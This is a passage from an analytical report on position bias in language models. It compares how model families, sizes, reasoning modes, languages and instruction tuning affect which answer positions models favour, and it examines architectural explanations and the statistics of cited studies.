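With five options, the two Llama models are the only one of the four same-family pairs to favour the same part of the list. Of the 24 pairs from different families, seven (29%) match, so models from the same family were no more alike than unrelated models. With four options, the models match in two of the three families where the researchers describe both. Pairs from different families match in half of the cases, because models in general favoured the first position.

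The two Gemini models are the clearest evidence that models of one family need not share a preference. They belong to the same generation but favoured different positions, and Pro spread its choices much more evenly than Flash. Models can also share a preference but differ in its strength. With four options, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini both favoured the first, but the older model did so only slightly.

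### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 such judges from four families. They used MT-Bench, a set of questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and DevBench, a set of software design tasks. They gave every judge each pair of answers in both orders.

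Each judge gets a score from −1 to +1 for the direction of its preference. A judge that always picks the first answer gets −1, one that always picks the second gets +1, and one that picks the same answer in both orders gets 0. A judge can also get 0 if it favors the first position as often as the second.

| Family | Judges | MT-Bench | DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 and 3.5 | 4 | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.75 |
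| Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 | 3 | 0.07 to 0.30 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| GPT and o1-mini | 5 | −0.12 to 0.06 | −0.13 to 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 3 | −0.05 to 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.25 |

The DevBench range for Gemini leaves out Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave unusable replies 96% of the time.

Family accounts for 56% of the variance in these scores on MT-Bench, compared with 21% expected by chance, and 58% on DevBench, compared with 23%. Shi and colleagues don't report these figures either. By a standard F-test, chance would produce shares this high about 2% to 3% of the time. Much of the result comes from the Claude models, as all four leaned towards the second answer on both benchmarks, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely did so on MT-Bench.

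The paper's appendix has scores for several more open models, including three Qwen2.5 models, a Llama 4 model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. With these five added to the calculation, family's share is 60% on MT-Bench but only 40% on DevBench. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.88 on DevBench, far from the other Llama judges. Qwen2.5 7B scored −0.45 on that benchmark, strongly favouring the first answer, while the two larger Qwen2.5 models slightly favoured the second.

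Shi and colleagues give two other reasons for believing in what they call a "familial property", and neither is strong. One is a regression in which the judge's identity significantly predicted position bias. But the regression treated every judge as a separate category instead of grouping the judges into four families. It therefore shows that judges differ, which could be true even if models of the same family had nothing in common.

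Their other reason is that models of the same family often reach the same verdicts. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o agreed with each other on more than 70% of MT-Bench pairs, and on more than 85% when ties were left out. GPT-3.5 Turbo disagreed with them on about 40% of pairs. Claude 3 Opus agreed closely with both Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those two agreed less with each other. The Gemini models agreed little with one another, while the larger Llama models agreed with one another and with the GPT models.

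Shi and colleagues conclude that the judges group mainly by ability and secondarily by family. However, two judges can agree because they both recognise the better answer, without either having a position preference. On more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, at least 80% of the judges gave the same verdict. Agreement on such easy pairs is weak evidence of a shared position preference. A better test would count only the pairs where both judges changed their verdict when the answers were swapped, and check whether they favoured the same position.

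Judges from one family can also share a bias that is easy to mistake for a position preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges give extra support to answers written by models of their own family. This bias depends on which model wrote an answer rather than where it appears, and the paper recommends testing the two biases separately.

The evidence for a family preference is weaker among more recent judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the share of wins for the first answer was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. GPT-5.4 mini was off by 1.3 and GPT-5.4 by 8.3. The four Claude models were more alike, all between 0.4 and 4.1. Across the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, family accounts for 21% of the variance, barely more than the 15% expected by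 chance.

Small tests can also exaggerate the differences between models of one family. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1 mini on 17. The paper presents the two as different kinds of judge because only the first result is statistically significant. But a difference of four questions out of 29 could easily arise by chance, so both models may have the same mild primacy bias.

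### An investment with a deadline

A comparison of 30 models shows why a shared ability to ignore order differs from a shared preference. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. In some prompts, the model had to judge the outcome by a deadline one to five years away. Only the six-month option could pay out by then, so a coherent model should always choose it.

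Qwen3 4B chose the ten-year option in 47% to 53% of these cases. The researchers traced this near-even split to answer position rather than uncertainty. Changing the reward size or label format made almost no difference.

The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and o3 chose the six-month option 95% to 100% of the time. Claude was the only family whose models all did so, but this doesn't mean they share a position preference, because correct answers don't reveal one. The smaller Claude models also relied on a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

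Qwen3 4B's results changed with the prompt. Without a deadline, its preference between the two investments was stable and hardly depended on their order. When the prompt added a deadline, its choice followed the order. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the same July 2025 version of the model as Tang and colleagues. Two models of one family tested on different prompts may therefore differ because of the prompts.

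### What could explain the conflict

The type of task can't fully explain why the evidence on shared family preferences is mixed. The strongest evidence that families share a preference comes from models writing questions, and the clearest evidence against it comes from models answering them. But the judges in *Judging the Judges* were choosing between given options, and their families still accounted for more than half of the variance on both benchmarks. The two Llama 3 models also agreed in the test with empty prompts.

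The preference a model family shares can change with the task, from an apparent primacy bias in one to no clear preference in another. Llama 3.1 8B put 47.9% of its correct answers first when writing. As a judge, it scored −0.03 on MT-Bench, close to neutral, and 0.25 on DevBench, a lean towards the second answer. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B also stayed close to neutral as judges.

The models' age doesn't explain the differences in results either. The original LLaMA and Llama 2, both from 2023, showed no family pattern, while the newer models tested by Tang and colleagues did. But Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 both date from 2024, and in the test with empty prompts, models agreed within one family and disagreed within the other. Judge models released between 2024 and 2026 showed almost no clustering by family in the strength of their bias.

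Models of one family can change a great deal between generations, including in which position they prefer. In the Italian test by Labruna and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 favoured the first of two irrelevant answers and Gemini 2 the second. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a similar reversal in investment choices between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B. Llama 4 Scout's score on DevBench is consistent with this. Models of the same generation may have more in common than models of the same family, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro show that this isn't reliable.

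The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. Norman and colleagues recorded the strength of each judge's bias but not its direction. Removing direction from the scores in *Judging the Judges* lowers the share of variance that family accounts for from 56% to 44% on MT-Bench and from 58% to 50% on DevBench. Similarly, with the written questions, family accounts for 90% of the variance in the share at A but 62% of the variance in the relative deviation, which doesn't record which position is overrepresented. Models of one family are therefore more alike in which position they favour than in how strongly they favour it. A large gap remains on MT-Bench between the 44% for the older judges and the 21% for the newer ones.

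Label bias could also hide a position preference that sibling models share in exam questions. If so, removing the labels should make siblings more alike, but in tests by Zheng and colleagues it often didn't. Without labels, LLaMA 13B had almost no bias left, while LLaMA 30B still had a lot. The smaller and larger versions of Vicuna 1.3 differed in the same way. In the writing task, removing the labels made the Qwen3 models more alike and the DeepSeek models less alike.

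The studies also differ in how their models were trained, and this is hard to separate from their other differences. Zheng and colleagues looked for a family pattern in LLaMA and Llama 2 base models, while all of Tang and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned. If a developer uses similar tuning data for a whole generation, tuning could make models in the same family more alike than pretraining did. Comparing families can't test this, because models in a family usually share both kinds of training. Testing it requires an experiment that swaps pretraining and tuning data between models.

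## How the preference changes with model size and with reasoning

Larger models might rely less on answer position. Li and colleagues tested eight models, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion. One of the eight was GPT-5.2, whose size OpenAI has not published.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst accuracy as the correct MMLU answer moved through the four positions. In the step-by-step columns, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In the last two columns, five solved examples came before each question.

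| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct, with examples | Step by step, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

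Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model significantly reduces its position bias. Apart from the smallest model's result, the direct answers in the table give little support for this. Qwen3 235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3 8B, and DeepSeek-V4, which is more than twice the size of DeepSeek-V3.2, has five times its gap. The decline with size is much clearer when the models reason first. Among the seven models of known size, the rank correlation between size and gap, calculated for this report, is −0.36 for direct answers and −0.85 for step-by-step answers, where −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap.

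The gap for direct answers doesn't decline steadily with the number of parameters used for each token either. Qwen3 30B and 235B are mixtures of experts, which use only about a tenth of their parameters for each token. Ordered by the number of parameters in use, the gaps of the five Qwen3 models are 15.3, 8.6, 6.6, 12.1 and 7.8.

Solved examples had a large effect on some models. With them, Qwen3 1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from first to second place, and DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rose from 1.6 to 10.1. Li and colleagues suspect that the answers in the examples were unevenly spread over the labels. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, has an average gap of 20.7 points across all four columns, but most of that comes from the 56.9-point loss. Qwen3 8B averages 5.4 and GPT-5.2 averages 4.4, a small difference for such different models.

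According to the paper's appendix, accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first, at A, though the gaps themselves don't show which position each model favours.

### Reasoning before the answer

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average gap from 8.0 to 3.5 points. The gap shrank for six models, stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and grew for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the improvement may come from models answering more questions correctly, but that can't explain all of it. Adding examples to the step-by-step prompt didn't raise overall accuracy, according to Li and colleagues, yet it reduced the gap for five of the eight models.

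They also tested thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, and call them "nearly immune" to position bias. This conclusion rests on two models from one developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across answer positions with its thinking mode on. DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve, because its gap was already only 1.5 points with the step-by-step prompt used in the comparison. It was less accurate with thinking than without, which the researchers attribute to overthinking simple questions.

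A model with similar accuracy across answer positions can still change its answers when the options are reordered. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), reasoning made a Llama model's recall more even across positions, reducing the standard deviation from 5.56 to 0.81. But reordering the options still changed its answer on 53.3% of questions, compared with 54.7% when it answered directly.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that if every option appears equally often at every position, the spread in how often a model picks each letter is the product of two factors. The first is the share of questions on which its choice changes with the order, and the second is how unevenly it picks letters on those questions. Reasoning can reduce the second factor without changing the first. Li and colleagues report only the gap, so answers may still change with the order in some cases where the gap is near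 zero.

The amount of reasoning may matter too. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested models on sorting items into ordered categories. The four models whose position effect didn't clearly exceed random variation also produced the longest hidden reasoning. But their answers generally varied more even when the order stayed the same, which makes a position effect harder to detect.

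### Other languages

Li and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test on questions translated into four languages, with 1,425 questions in each. With samples this size, chance alone could produce a gap of a point or two.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
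| Qwen3 30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The smallest model again has the largest average gap outside English, at 18.1 points. But GPT-5.2 averages 9.2 points, the same as Qwen3 8B, mainly because its gap in Chinese is 20.8 points. Li and colleagues don't explain that gap, or why Qwen3 32B has a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and less than four in every other language. DeepSeek-V4 is the only model with a small gap in all five languages.

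### Choices without a correct answer

Reasoning can have the opposite effect when there is no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested four small open models on investment choices, with each model either answering immediately or explaining its reasoning first. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, shows how often each model would choose the first of two investments it valued equally.

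| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 24% |

Three models favoured the first option much more strongly after reasoning, and Qwen3 8B switched to the second. These percentages exaggerate the change somewhat. A model's answer is nearly settled by the time it has written out its reasons, so both position and content seem to affect it more. But relative to the effect of return and risk, the effect of position still grew by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.2. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may rationalise the bias instead of correcting it.

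Model size had no consistent effect in the same study. When two investments were equally valuable, position determined 38% of the choices of Llama 3.1 8B and 59% of those of the 70B model. In the Qwen3 family, the share fell with size, from 53% for the 8B model to 39% for the 14B.

Reasoning reduced position bias in a more recent model's answers to moral dilemmas. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured this bias on a scale from −1 (always towards the last option) to +1 (always towards the first). Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from −0.13 without reasoning to −0.02 with maximum reasoning, though a bias related to the words "yes" and "no" persisted. Turning reasoning on may not be enough, because Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 96.5% of cases when Huang requested a low level.

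The investment and dilemma studies differ in both models and method. The small models were told to explain themselves, whereas Sonnet 4.6 used a built-in reasoning mode. Running a small model and a large one on the same pairs, each with and without reasoning, would help show which difference matters.

There is often no clear correct answer when a model judges which of two texts is better. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models tended to favour the last option on questions of human preference, but position affected them much less on factual questions. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, showed a similar preference for the last option, so reasoning may not be the cause.

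Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models would all stay within five percentage points of an even split when judging, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8. Small and cheap models were generally the most biased in their tests, and Qwen3 8B was the furthest from an even split, at 19.2 points. But GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-5.4 mini, so the pattern doesn't hold within every model family.

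Several models newer than GPT-5.2 still have a clear position preference when they answer without reasoning. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. He showed every pair in both orders and scored position bias from 0 (no effect) to 1 (always the same position).

| Model | Position bias | Choices that changed with the order |
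|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.36 | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.45 | 46.2% |

The Gemma and Qwen models are of similar size, so size can't explain the large difference between them. New models can also have a strong position bias, as *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports for the even newer GPT-6 Luna in tests of spatial awareness.

### Size and reasoning when models write

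Tang and colleagues' conclusion about the writing task is almost the opposite of what Li and colleagues found for answering. They observe that larger models such as Qwen3 30B Instruct placed correct answers less evenly than smaller ones such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. But those models come from different families, which differ in much more than size. The table compares models within a family, using the relative standard deviation of their position shares.

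| Comparison | School subjects | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.35 → 0.43 |
| Qwen3 4B → 30B Instruct | 0.63 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct → Thinking | 0.70 → 0.52 | 0.94 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-Chat → Reasoner | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.77 → 1.03 |

The larger model was more biased in three of the four size comparisons and about equally biased in the fourth. This is only weak evidence that size makes the bias worse, because the models differ in other ways. Qwen3 30B uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 4B model, so it is unclear which should count as larger. The two Llama models also belong to different versions, 3.2 and 3.1. Still, there is no sign in either family that larger models spread correct answers more evenly.

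Tang and colleagues also report that reasoning variants are less biased than their counterparts. This is true of Qwen3 30B in both tasks, and of a larger Qwen3 model that wrote questions about images, whose bias score fell from 0.83 to 0.67. The pattern doesn't hold consistently for DeepSeek. DeepSeek-Reasoner was slightly less biased than DeepSeek-Chat on school subjects but had the highest bias score of all ten models on news articles. Its published scores imply that it put about two thirds of the correct answers for the news questions at position B.

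DeepSeek R1 and V3 are different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen also tuned its Instruct and Thinking versions separately. Turning reasoning on and off in a single model would separate the effect of reasoning from that of training.

### How knowledge can hide a preference

The results of the two tasks most likely differ because a model's knowledge can hide its position preference when it answers questions, but not when it writes them. Larger models know more answers and reasoning helps them find others, so the gap can shrink even if the preference stays the same.

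A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, choosing position i with probability qᵢ. Then

accuracy at position i = k + (1 − k) × qᵢ

gap = (1 − k) × (largest q − smallest q)

Li and colleagues' tables don't give the accuracies, so the averages used here are hypothetical. If Qwen3 1.7B averages 55%, it must be guessing on 60% of the questions, and its gap of 15.3 points means that its guesses favour one position over another by about 26 points. If GPT-5.2 averages 90%, it must be guessing on only about 13%, and its gap of 3.6 points means that its guesses favour one position by about 27 points. Qwen's gap is about four times as large, but the two models would have almost the same preference when guessing.

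Harder questions should therefore bring the preference back, and there is some evidence that they do. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), models had to identify the correct one of two formal mathematical proofs. GPT-5.2 was right 69.7% of the time when the correct proof came first and 58.6% when it came second, a gap of 11.1 points. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% and 69.7% of the time, a gap of 15.3 points. Unlike MMLU, the test has two options instead of four and covers a different subject, so difficulty may not be the only reason that GPT-5.2's gap is larger here. *Bits or permutations?* also cites a study by Tamba, who tried every order of the options on four models and could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors for the bias to show.

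*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* took 8,128 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges and showed models only the four answer options. Without the question, a model can use little of what it knows to pick an answer. The table shows how often some of the models chose each position.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 28% | 31% | 33% |
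| Ministral 8B | 2% | 25% | 45% | 29% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5% | 21% | 31% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |

DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of only 1.5 points on English MMLU with step-by-step reasoning, but here it chose the second position 59% of the time and hardly ever the first. A small gap evidently doesn't rule out a position preference. The effect of size is again inconsistent. Llama 3.3 70B was far more balanced than Llama 3.1 8B, but the two Mistral models were about equally uneven, and both avoided the first position.

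GPT-5.6's even spread of choices across positions is harder to interpret, because it picked the correct option 51.5% of the time without seeing the question. In a smaller test with 400 of the questions, the researchers moved the correct option through all four positions. GPT-5.6's accuracy varied by 8.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 52.8 points. Reasoning may account for some of the difference, since GPT-5.6 always reasons before it answers and Sonnet answered directly.

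Results from GPT-OSS-120B show that knowledge can't be the whole explanation. With the question hidden, the model was right only 26.7% of the time, close to guessing, yet it chose all four positions almost equally often. When it wrote questions for Zhao and colleagues, it put more than half of the correct answers at C. Hiding the question didn't produce this preference for C, so the two tasks must differ in some other way as well.

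To find out how much knowledge matters, researchers could have several sizes of one model family write multiple-choice questions, then use a program to shuffle the options. Every model would answer all the questions twice, once in full and once with only the options visible. If larger models merely have more knowledge, their accuracy on the full questions should depend less on where the correct answer appears, but they should favor certain positions just as strongly when they write questions or see only the options. If size weakens the preference itself, position should matter less in all three cases. Repeating the test on the same models with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning weakens the preference or merely helps models find the correct answer.

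## What training contributes

When researchers hid the exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B nearly always chose the first option, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro favoured the second. Knowledge can't explain these habits, so they must come from how the developers built or trained the models. The possible sources are the architecture (fixed before training starts), the pretraining text, and the instruction tuning that follows. For some of these, researchers have only a mechanism, an account of how the cause could produce a preference, while for others they have found a correlation between a kind of training and a preference. The strongest evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change the suspected cause and check whether the preference changes too.

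### Reading in one direction

Almost all current chatbots run on transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, giving some tokens more weight than others. Language models add a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could copy that token from the input.

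Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, show mathematically how the mask favours early text. Suppose there are four options of one token each, and every token spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. In the first layer, the first option draws only from itself, the second draws half from the first and half from itself, and the fourth draws a quarter from each of the four. In the second layer, the fourth again draws a quarter from each, but half of the second option and a third of the third now come from the first. The fourth therefore receives the first option's content both directly and through the other options. The table shows what the fourth token consists of after each layer.

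| Layers | First option | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Content plays no part in this. Wu and colleagues prove that even when attention is unequal, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. For any later token j, the share after t layers is at most

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

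where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The bound falls faster the later the token comes.

The proof covers networks made of attention alone. Real transformers also carry each token's own representation past the attention step, which should slow the drift towards the first token. The first token of a prompt usually belongs to the instructions, so option A benefits only from coming a little earlier than B, C and D. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* presents the work as the discovery of a root cause, which overstates what the proof shows about answer options.

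The theory also implies that deeper models should favour early text more. In the test with hidden questions, however, Llama 3.3 70B rarely chose the first option, even though it has 80 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has only 32. Comparing two models with different training can't refute the theory, but it suggests that training can outweigh the effect of the architecture.

Wu and colleagues also tested the theory on small networks, which they trained to find the one item in a list of eight that matched a query. Although the match was equally likely to be at any position during training, the networks did better when it came early, and adding layers strengthened this bias. This experiment is an intervention, because the researchers changed the architecture and kept the data the same, but the networks were far simpler than a chatbot.

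In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) compared model designs that read in different directions. They trained models from scratch to repeat lists of 64 nouns in any order, with every noun counting equally. Models built like GPT-2 and Llama recalled nearly all the nouns but tended to start from the beginning of the list. So did a recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. T5, a Google design that reads the whole list in both directions before writing, was about equally likely to start anywhere.

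T5 differs from the other models in more than its reading direction, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that direction is the cause. In trained transformers, the first token often attracts a large share of the attention even when it carries little meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink. In a second, more direct experiment, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with strong sinks. The models lost their advantage at the start of the list and also recalled less of the rest. The same disruption made almost no difference in a separate task that required only the last few nouns.

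However, attention can't be the only cause of primacy. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports it in models that read in order but keep a running summary instead of using attention. The models were trained on an artificial memory task, so they could not have learned the effect from human text. All these experiments test how models find or recall items, not which of several options they choose.

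### Why this doesn't produce a center bias

The causal mask produces a slope from the first option down to the last, and on a slope the middle options never beat both ends. A different part of the architecture can produce a hump. Many transformers weaken attention between distant tokens, which works against the pull of early text. For one such scheme, Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token x places back, after t layers, is roughly proportional to

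(number of routes through the layers) × e^(−mx)

where m sets how quickly attention fades. The number of routes rises with distance while the second factor falls, so influence peaks at a distance of

x* = t ÷ (e^m − 1)

With 30 layers and m = 0.1, influence peaks about 285 tokens back. Depending on the length of the text, that position could fall in the third option in one question and in the instructions in another. If the prompt is shorter than 285 tokens, the first token has the most influence. A preference for the middle options in both short and long questions would need another explanation.

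In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2, a model from 2019, that make it consistently favour A. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's unfinished state in the middle layers into token probabilities. With it they identified attention components, and vectors in the layers that process each token separately, that pushed the model towards A. Altering these parts reduced the preference and improved accuracy, which is good evidence that they cause the preference in GPT-2. A was always the first option, though, so these parts may favour the letter rather than the position. The experiment also doesn't show how training created them.

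### The answer-key hypothesis

A model could learn a center bias from its training text. The text presumably contains many multiple-choice questions with their answers, and if the correct ones are too often at B and C, the model may learn to expect them there. Even a mild skew could have a large effect. Let sᵢ be the share of correct answers at position i in the training text, and pᵢ the probability that the model gives that position when it has no other clue. Training reduces the average loss,

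−Σ sᵢ log pᵢ

which is lowest when pᵢ = sᵢ. If the shares are 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, the model should learn those same probabilities. But if it then always gives the most probable answer, it will choose B or C every time it doesn't know.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues supports one step of this argument. They trained some of their small networks on lists in which the match was always in the middle. Networks with positional encodings, which give a transformer information about each token's position, learned to favour the middle, but networks with only a causal mask still favoured the beginning. Skewed data can therefore teach a preference that the mask alone does not produce. However, no real collection of exam questions would be as completely skewed as these lists.

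The hypothesis also depends on where the correct answers fall in real training data. Human test writers tend to put them in the middle positions, but the finished keys of professional tests are nearly even, so the overall skew depends on the mix of sources. Researchers could count the answer positions for models with public training data, such as Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, but this would show only a correlation. To test for a causal effect, they could shuffle the options in the training questions, retrain the model and see whether its center bias disappears.

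Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Models of one family trained on the same data have favoured different letters, which a shared answer key can't explain by itself. If pretraining taught models to favour the middle, base models should already do so, but those in the Japanese test described below mostly favour the first option.

### Base models and their tuned versions

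Comparing a base model with its tuned version is a simple way to see what tuning changes, but published comparisons have produced conflicting results. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models*, conclude that tuning amplifies primacy bias. They gave four pairs of base and tuned models short user requests and up to 150 labels to choose from, and moved the correct label through every position. In their plots, putting the correct label at the front raises accuracy more for the tuned models than for the base models.

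The figures for the 150-label test are less clear. The table shows each model's accuracy with the labels in their given order and with the correct label always first.

| Pair | Given order, base → tuned | Correct first, base → tuned | Gain in points, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% → 12% | 26% → 51% | 23 → 39 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8% → 2% | 46% → 18% | 38 → 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% → 37% | 36% → 63% | 16 → 26 |
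| Mistral 7B | 41% → 39% | 77% → 68% | 36 → 29 |

The gain from putting the correct label first grew with tuning in two pairs and shrank in the other two. The direction of the change can depend on whether the gain is measured in points or as a ratio. In Llama 2 7B, the gain rose from 23 to 39 points, but accuracy with the correct label first went from about nine times the original accuracy to about four times. Several of these models could hardly do the task. The base Llama 2 7B missed the correct label 74% of the time even when it came first, which makes a position preference hard to detect.

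In *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Intepretability in Large Language Models*, Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025) found mostly the opposite on the ARC science questions. They placed the correct answer in each of the four positions. To measure primacy, they ignored the cases where the model chose D and calculated how unevenly it chose among A, B and C. Their score is the relative deviation R, which can reach 1.41 with three options. The table gives their results for the easier half of ARC. FLOR is a version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, that was pretrained further to adapt it to particular languages.

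| Pair | Accuracy, base → tuned | Primacy score, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 1.7B | 28% → 66% | 1.15 → 0.15 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 32% → 80% | 1.04 → 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 82% → 88% | 0.14 → 0.04 |
| FLOR 1.3B | 28% → 28% | 1.03 → 1.10 |
| FLOR 6.3B | 35% → 35% | 0.98 → 1.02 |

If B and C were equally popular, a score of 1.15 would mean A received about 88% of the choices, and 0.15 would mean about 40%. Mina and colleagues conclude that tuned models are usually less biased and give FLOR 1.3B as an example, but their table shows its score rising slightly after tuning.

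The scores fell only where accuracy rose, so the tuned models may have guessed less often. A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. If tuning had taught each model more answers without changing its guessing habit, the scores would have dropped to about 0.6 for BLOOM 1.7B, 0.35 for BLOOM 7.1B and 0.09 for Mistral. The actual scores were less than half of these values, so tuning seems to have weakened the habit itself.

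The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, uses the same kind of ARC test. It also reports smaller primacy effects in tuned models than in base models, and in larger models than in smaller ones. The models chose B more often than D, so an apparent recency bias turned out to be more primacy.

A Japanese test shows that tuning can also reverse a preference. *Analyzing Social Biases in Japanese Large Language Models* (Yanaka, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced JBBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. A typical question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and asks which was forgetful, with "unknown" as a third option. The three options appeared in every order, so an unbiased model would choose each position about a third of the time. LLM-jp is a Japanese model trained from scratch, and the Swallow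 models are versions of Llama with further training on Japanese.

| Pair | Accuracy, base → tuned | Base: first / second / third | Tuned: first / second / third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp 13B | 38% → 34% | 73.4 / 16.0 / 10.6% | 0.3 / 20.8 / 78.8% |
| Swallow 13B (Llama 2) | 46% → 49% | 48.3 / 39.0 / 12.7% | 62.8 / 28.0 / 9.1% |
| Swallow 70B (Llama 2) | 63% → 71% | 41.1 / 37.9 / 21.0% | 36.7 / 38.1 / 25.2% |
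| Swallow 70B (Llama 3) | 66% → 83% | 35.3 / 36.1 / 28.5% | 33.9 / 35.7 / 30.3% |

After tuning, LLM-jp went from a strong primacy bias to a strong recency bias. The summed deviation barely reflects this reversal, rising only from 0.80 to 0.91, because it ignores direction. Both before and after tuning, the model could barely do the task, with accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. Each prompt also contained three solved examples, and the tuned model may have reacted to their answers differently from the base model.

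Across the ARC and JBBQ results, tuning raised accuracy by six points or more in five of the nine pairs, and the choices became more even in all five. In the other four, accuracy rose by three points at most, and the choices became less even. This is only a correlation, and part of it arises because more accurate models guess less often. But it accounts for much of the conflict, because it means the effect of tuning on position bias depends on whether tuning makes the model better at the task.

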